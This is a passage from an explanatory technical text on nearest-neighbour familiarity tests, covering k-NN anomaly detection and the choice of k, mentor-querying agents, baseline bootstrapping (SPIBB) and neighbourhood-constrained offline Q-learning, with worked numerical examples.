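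Requiring more neighbours protects against this. Adding j points to the training set raises any ball count by at most j, so an input whose ball was empty stays flagged as long as j is at most k − 1. In terms of distances, the new k-th neighbour is at least as far away as the old (k − j)-th one. Inputs that already have some neighbours need fewer added points to be accepted. For example, an input at 1.248 has two points of group A within 0.25, so with k = 5, three planted points are enough.

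Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, analyse the case where a share ε of the training distribution is anomalous. Their score, the distance to a measure, combines the distances to the k nearest training points:

D_q(x) = ( (1/k) · sum of d(x, x_i)^q over the k nearest points )^(1/q).

With q = 1 it is the mean distance to the k neighbours, and as q grows without limit it becomes the k-NN distance.

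They assume that normal and anomalous data occupy regions at least Δ apart, and that a ball of radius r around a normal input x contains at least a fraction a(x)r^b of the normal distribution, capped at 1. The exponent b acts as the intrinsic dimension, and a(x) is larger deep inside the normal region than near its boundary. A further condition prevents small errors in probability from causing large errors in distance.

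For the k-NN distance, the main step of the argument takes two comparisons. Around a normal input, the ball reaches a share k/n of all the data by radius (k / (n(1 − ε)a(x)))^(1/b) at the latest. Around an anomalous one, a ball smaller than Δ contains no normal data and so at most a share ε. If k/n is greater than ε, the ball has to grow to at least Δ. The score therefore separates the two whenever

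(k / (n(1 − ε)a(x)))^(1/b) < Δ.

Gu and colleagues call the part of the normal region where such a condition holds the "safety zone". They require a somewhat wider separation to allow for chance variation in a finite sample, and they prove that the result then holds with high probability for future inputs too. Normal inputs outside the zone, near the boundary, may still look anomalous. In a simulation, more normal points at the edge were misclassified as a cluster of five anomalies moved closer.

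The ratio k/n must exceed ε, because if at least k anomalous points coincide, their k-NN distance is zero and they look more familiar than any normal point.

The mean distance needs a larger k than the k-NN distance to give the same protection. If the anomalies are all at the same point and k/n is 2ε, half of an anomaly's neighbours are at distance 0, so its mean distance can be as low as Δ/2, while its k-NN distance is at least Δ. This may explain some of Gu and colleagues' results on real data. The two scores were close on most of the 23 data sets, but on one data set of handwritten digits the k-NN distance had an AUROC of 0.842 and the mean distance had 0.537.

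### The cost to small valid groups

With a high k, a detector also flags valid groups that have few training examples. Three planted points with the same spacing as the valid group at 30.0, 30.1 and 30.2 would give the same counts and distances. With r at 0.25, the detector therefore accepts both groups if k is at most 3 and flags both if k is larger.

Under Gu and colleagues' condition, a k large enough to detect clustered anomalies can also make small groups of valid examples look anomalous. If up to 1% of 50,000 training examples may be anomalous, and these may all lie in one place, k must be at least 501. A valid group of 300 examples far from the rest would then look anomalous. If the anomalies were spread evenly over ten distant places, k = 51 would be enough, and the group of 300 could pass.

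Near-duplicates increase the required k. If one video is included by mistake, 30 consecutive frames from it count as 30 neighbours. An operator could limit this effect by counting each recording once.

The choice of k therefore depends on which error is worse. If anyone can contribute training data, a high k is a sensible precaution. If experts have checked the data and rare cases matter, such as a few dozen snowstorms among thousands of road scenes, a low k does less harm. If neither error is acceptable, people can inspect the small groups directly, delete the bad examples and set a lower k for the valid groups.

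## How a familiarity threshold decides when a system acts or defers

Some systems use a familiarity test to decide what to do next. A false alarm then wastes a person's time or makes the system pass up a better action, and a miss lets it act where it has little evidence. Several reinforcement-learning methods use a neighbourhood test when choosing an action. If a case is unfamiliar by this test, the system may ask a person, return to a policy that already works, or rule the action out.

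### Asking a mentor

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learns while it works and can ask a mentor for help, such as a backup driver in an autonomous vehicle. It focuses on errors that later good behaviour cannot repair, such as a crash. Suppose one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, the agent cannot tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a high reward.

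At each step, the agent observes a state, a vector of n numbers, and a default learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent stores the earlier states in which it asked for help, along with the mentor's action in each. If the mentor demonstrated the proposed action in a stored state within distance ε of the current one, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it asks the mentor for help, does what the mentor would do, and stores the new demonstration. This is a fixed-radius test with a minimum of one point, run separately for each action.

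Because the test depends on the action, the agent may ask for help even in a familiar state. In the running example, suppose the mentor has demonstrated "left" throughout group A and "right" throughout group B, and ε = 0.25. At 0.5, the agent can go left on its own, but it asks for help if the default algorithm proposes "right", because the nearest demonstration of "right" is 9.5 away. At 5, the agent asks for help whichever action the algorithm proposes.

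The store also fills more evenly than an ordinary training set. Suppose the agent starts with an empty store and its proposals always match the mentor's action. It then asks the mentor only when no demonstration of that action lies within ε, so stored demonstrations of the same action are more than 0.25 apart. Group A has room for at most 4 of them and group B for at most 40, although the agent visits A nine times as often. Requiring five demonstrations within ε would partly protect against a mistaken one, but the agent could have to ask five times as many questions.

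### The trade between errors and questions

Copying a demonstration from a nearby state is safe only if the action works about as well in the new state. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalization. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and μ(s, a) the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. The assumption is that, for some constant L and all states s and s′,

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

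If L = 0.1 and the demonstration is 0.01 away, copying it adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe.

Whether the assumption holds depends on how the numbers describe the state. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. But if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would violate the assumption for any moderate L. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to find the exact distance to the nearest relevant demonstration.

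The assumption limits how much risk each error can add. When the agent acts alone and chooses a different action from the mentor's, the mentor has already demonstrated the agent's action on an input within ε of the current one, so the error adds at most Lε to the risk. If the default algorithm disagrees with the mentor at most R times on average, the expected extra risk over the whole run is at most LεR.

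A smaller ε reduces the loss from each error but leads to more questions. If the agent asks about a proposal that turns out to be wrong, the question counts towards R. If the proposal was right, the new demonstration is more than ε from every earlier demonstration of that action. A region of diameter D in n dimensions can hold only about (D/ε)^n such points, up to a constant factor, so these questions eventually stop. Halving ε halves the loss from an error but multiplies the limit on these questions by 2^n, which is 4 in two dimensions and 512 in nine.

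The agent also asks some questions at random, and the default algorithm learns the mentor's policy from the answers. Over a horizon of T steps, the agent asks a random question with probability b/T at each step, for an expected total of b. In a familiar state, the agent still takes its own proposed action after a random question, and the answer only improves later proposals. A larger b reduces R.

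Plaut and colleagues balance these effects by setting

ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and b = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

The table shows results for T = 1,000,000. The last column is the number of cubes of side ε that fit in a cube of side 1, a rough guide to how many demonstrations of one action it takes to cover that space.

| State dimension n | ε | Random questions b | Share of steps | Cubes of side ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
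| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 3% | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 251,000 | 25% | 63,000 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 501,000 | 50% | 251,000 |

In nine dimensions the agent accepts a demonstration 25 times as far away as it would in two, and it still asks at random on half of all steps. Reducing that share to 10% would take a horizon of 10^20 steps. The formula for the threshold ε also doesn't account for the units of distance. Measuring the same states in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every distance by 100 but leaves ε unchanged, so the agent asks more often. The bounds account for units only through L and the diameter of the region.

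### What the guarantee covers

With these settings, the expected extra risk compared with the mentor is at most of order

L · T^(−1/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

which tends to zero as the horizon grows. Here d is the VC dimension of the class of policies that the mentor's policy belongs to. It is the largest number of states on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two actions, so a richer class has a larger d. The constant σ limits how concentrated the states can be: no region may have more than 1/σ times its probability under some fixed reference distribution. At T = 1,000,000 the power of T is only 0.1 for n = 2 and 0.5 for n = 9, so the bound is far from zero in either case.

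Plaut and colleagues then extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They compare the agent's total reward, at most 1 per step, with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. The agent's expected shortfall is at most of order

L · T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) · (d log T + 1/σ),

and the expected number of questions is at most of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) times a factor that depends on d, σ and the diameter of the region the agent visits. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per step and the share of steps with a question tend to zero. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that for large n the growth is only barely slower than T. The comparison is with the mentor, so an agent with a poor mentor may do no better than the mentor does.

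These bounds require local generalization for the transition probabilities between states. The agent must also observe the state fully and know the policy class. The version above handles two actions, and running one copy of the learner per action extends it to more. A related version lets an adversary choose the states without any limit on concentration, but it requires the policy class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

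Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, even with local generalization, any algorithm whose number of questions grows more slowly than the time horizon T does arbitrarily badly in the worst case if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complex. This holds even when the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe. The distance test limits the harm from each error, but the default algorithm must also learn the mentor's policy well enough to keep errors rare.

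The 2025 paper compares its need for exact distances to the need for a perfect OOD detector. Embeddings like those in Li and colleagues' experiment, which placed dogs among cats, would break the guarantee because the agent would act without asking for help in a state that only looked familiar. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it requires a lot of computation. They expect that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could considerably reduce the number of questions the agent asks.

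### Returning to a known policy

Often nobody is available to ask, but an existing policy already works reasonably well. The aim of safe policy improvement is to use a log of this baseline policy's behaviour to train a better policy that is very unlikely to do worse. In 2019 Romain Laroche, Paul Trichelair and Rémi Tachet des Combes proposed a method for this called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB).

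SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the log for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy keeps the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best. Suppose the baseline chooses three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the last is rare in the log. The new policy keeps the third action's probability at 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to whichever of the first two looks better.

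With continuous states the exact same state hardly ever recurs, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. SPIBB then uses a pseudo-count. Each logged state x_i in which the baseline took the same action adds

max(0, 1 − d(x, x_i))

to the pseudo-count for the current state x, where d is a suitably scaled distance. A logged state at distance 0 adds 1, one at distance 0.6 adds 0.4, and anything at distance 1 or more adds nothing. The pseudo-count is a ball count of radius 1 with weights that fall to zero at the edge, so a point crossing the edge does not make it jump.

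The table compares it with a plain count in the running example, assuming that every training point has the same recorded action and that one unit of scaled distance equals 0.25 on the line.

| Query | Ball count, r = 0.25 | Pseudo-count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 451 | 225 |
| 15.05 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 1.2 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The pseudo-count narrows the gap in familiarity between the queries at 1.2 and 15.05, because most of the points near 1.2 are close to the edge of the ball. It still ranks the OOD query at 1.2 as more familiar. With a threshold of 3, the system would depart from the baseline at 1.2 and return to it at 15.05, the opposite of what it should do.

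Systems count examples because estimates from only a few are unreliable. With a finite number of states, the bound on the error in an action's estimated value shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples of that action in that state. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives a bound of √((2/N) · log(2|X||A|/δ)) times the largest possible value, for |X| states, |A| actions and a failure probability of δ. With 50 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, it takes 18 examples to bring this bound below the largest possible value, and about 1,800 to bring it below a tenth of that.

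A fixed threshold also treats counts just above and just below it very differently. Soft-SPIBB, the method in the same paper, replaces the threshold with a budget in each state. If e(x, a) is the error bound for an action, π the new policy and π_b the baseline, then

sum over actions of e(x, a) · |π(a|x) − π_b(a|x)| ≤ budget.

Suppose the budget is 0.2. Moving probability p between two common actions with error bounds of 0.1 uses 0.2p of the budget, so the policy can change completely. Moving p from a common action to a rare one with an error bound of 0.9 uses p, so at most 0.2 can move. The system can therefore depart partly from the baseline instead of either following or ignoring it.

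Nadjahi and colleagues tested SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB on a simulated helicopter with nine possible actions, using a pseudo-count based on Euclidean distance. Over 300 training runs, they measured the mean score and the mean of the worst 10% of runs. Ordinary Q-learning with a neural network, trained on 10,000 logged steps, had a mean score of 0.22, but its worst 10% averaged −1, the penalty for flying too fast. SPIBB and Soft-SPIBB beat the baseline on both measures. At their best settings, the worst 10% of their runs scored higher than the baseline's mean. Soft-SPIBB did better than SPIBB and was less sensitive to its setting.

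The experiment supports returning to the baseline where data are scarce. It is weaker evidence for the choice of pseudo-count, because Nadjahi and colleagues leave comparisons with other pseudo-counts to future work. The helicopter's two-dimensional position and velocity are also far easier to compare by Euclidean distance than embeddings with hundreds of coordinates. The safety proofs do not extend to neural networks, so this one simulated task is the only evidence for the continuous case.

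### Neighbourhoods around recorded actions

Offline Q-learning also trains a policy from a fixed log, but without requiring the policy that produced the log. It estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. To update an estimate, it adds the recorded reward to the highest Q-value in the next state. If this maximum covers every possible action, it tends to come from actions that are missing from the log and whose values the network overestimates. Further updates then spread the error to earlier states.

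Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take the maximum Q-value only over actions within a radius ε of an action recorded in that state. The radius measures distance between actions, not states. A radius of zero would allow only recorded actions, which would avoid the overestimates but prevent the policy from finding anything better than the log contains. A large radius brings the overestimates back.

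Each recorded action gets its own radius,

ε · e^(−αA(s, a)),

where A(s, a) is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the average action in that state, and α sets how strongly the radius responds. With α = 1, an action with an advantage of 1 gets a radius of 0.37ε, and one with an advantage of −1 gets 2.7ε. Mao and colleagues argue that good actions in real logs tend to cluster closely, so a small radius around them is enough, while poor actions are more spread out and leave more room for improvement nearby.

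The local outlier factor adjusts distances to the spacing of the data, whereas here the radius depends on the quality of the recorded action. Two actions with equally sparse surroundings can therefore have very different radii. The worst actions have the widest balls, which reach farthest from the data, where the Q-values may be least reliable. The low values of those actions could offset some of this risk, because the Q-value of a nearby action would have to be greatly overestimated before the maximum selected it.

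Mao and colleagues prove that, with enough recorded actions, the union of fixed-radius balls comes within ε of the full set of actions that the logged policy might take in a state. For example, if the logged policy picks a number uniformly between 0 and 1, the theorem requires 106 recorded actions in the same state for ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. A log of continuous states may contain only one action per state. The union is then a single ball, and the theorem gives little assurance about its coverage.

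The radius also limits how far the new policy can drift from the states in the log. If a policy obeys the constraint for a fixed radius ε, the distribution of states it visits is within a total variation distance of γKε/(2(1 − γ)) of the distribution for some policy that uses only recorded actions. K limits how fast the next state changes with the action, and the discount factor γ is the weight on each step's reward relative to the step before. At γ = 0.99 the bound is 49.5Kε. Total variation distance is never more than 1, so the bound is informative only if Kε is below about 0.02.

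The resulting method, ANQ, searches for the best action inside each ball and then approximates the maximum over all the balls. Mao and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks of simulated walking and maze navigation. They also report that ANQ outperforms methods with other kinds of constraint when the data are noisy or limited.

PRDC, which Yuhang Ran and colleagues published in 2023, uses a nearest neighbour instead of a radius. For a given state and the policy's action in it, PRDC finds the nearest recorded state–action pair and penalises the policy in proportion to the distance. A weight on the state coordinates determines how easily the neighbour can come from a different state. The policy can therefore learn a good action recorded in a similar state, while ANQ's balls contain only variations on actions recorded in the same state. Like any k-NN search, PRDC always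 finds a neighbour, however distant, but the penalty still favours actions near the data.

### Neighbours in a planning decision

Neighbourhoods can influence a decision without making the system defer. In *Decision Aware Origin-Destination Demand Estimation with Structurally Constrained Data*, Wang, Fan and Royset (2026) estimate how many people travel between each pair of places and use the estimates to decide, for example, which roads to improve. They describe fixed-radius and fixed-count neighbourhoods as ways to select similar past cases, whose errors show how uncertain a new estimate is.

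Their experiments use only the k-NN version, which averages past demand over the k most similar cases. They report no results for a fixed radius and do not vary k, so the study does not measure how the choice of neighbourhood changes the decisions.

One of its examples shows when the choice of neighbourhood would matter. The best decision depends on whether demand on one route is above 50, and the true demand is 49. The historical average is 53.62, which leads to the wrong decision. Wang and colleagues' method gives 49.90, which leads to the right one, even though its mean squared error across all three routes is about four times that of the historical average. Two neighbourhoods would lead to different decisions if they produced estimates of 49 and 51, but not if they produced 30 and 45.

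### Distant inputs with determined answers

All these methods treat distance from the data as a reason for caution. This is appropriate if the data constrain answers only for nearby inputs, as local generalization assumes. But if the system has a rule that holds for all inputs, its answers far from the data can be as certain as those nearby.

Suppose every training point in the running example has a label equal to three times its position. If we assume only that labels change by at most 4 per unit of distance, the nearest points of groups A and B limit the label at position 5 to between 10 and 19. If we instead know that the label is a fixed multiple of the position, one training point is enough to determine that the label is 15, even though the query is just as far from the data.

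In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) test this difference on a radial chirp, a wave pattern whose frequency changes with distance from a centre. A model that recovered the exact rule from the training data could determine the answer to 56.3% of the distant queries, but distance-based scores rated those queries the most uncertain. A detector using such a score would abstain on these determined queries, and loosening its threshold would tend to admit the undetermined ones first.

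A distance detector may still be right to abstain on behalf of an ordinary neural network. In the same test, ensembles of deep networks gave confident wrong answers to the queries that the exact rule settled. Abstaining would have prevented those errors, even though the data contained enough information to answer. An operator deciding when to defer usually needs to know whether the particular model can answer a distant query, rather than whether the query is answerable in principle.

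The 56.3% also depends on the set of rules the model may consider. Rocha and colleagues note that the data determine an answer only relative to such a set. Allowing more rules could leave more queries undetermined, while a set that excludes the true rule could lead a model to give a wrong answer with certainty far from the data. The figure comes from one synthetic pattern with a known rule. Nobody has an exact rule of this kind for photographs or road scenes, so distance may be the best evidence available for them.
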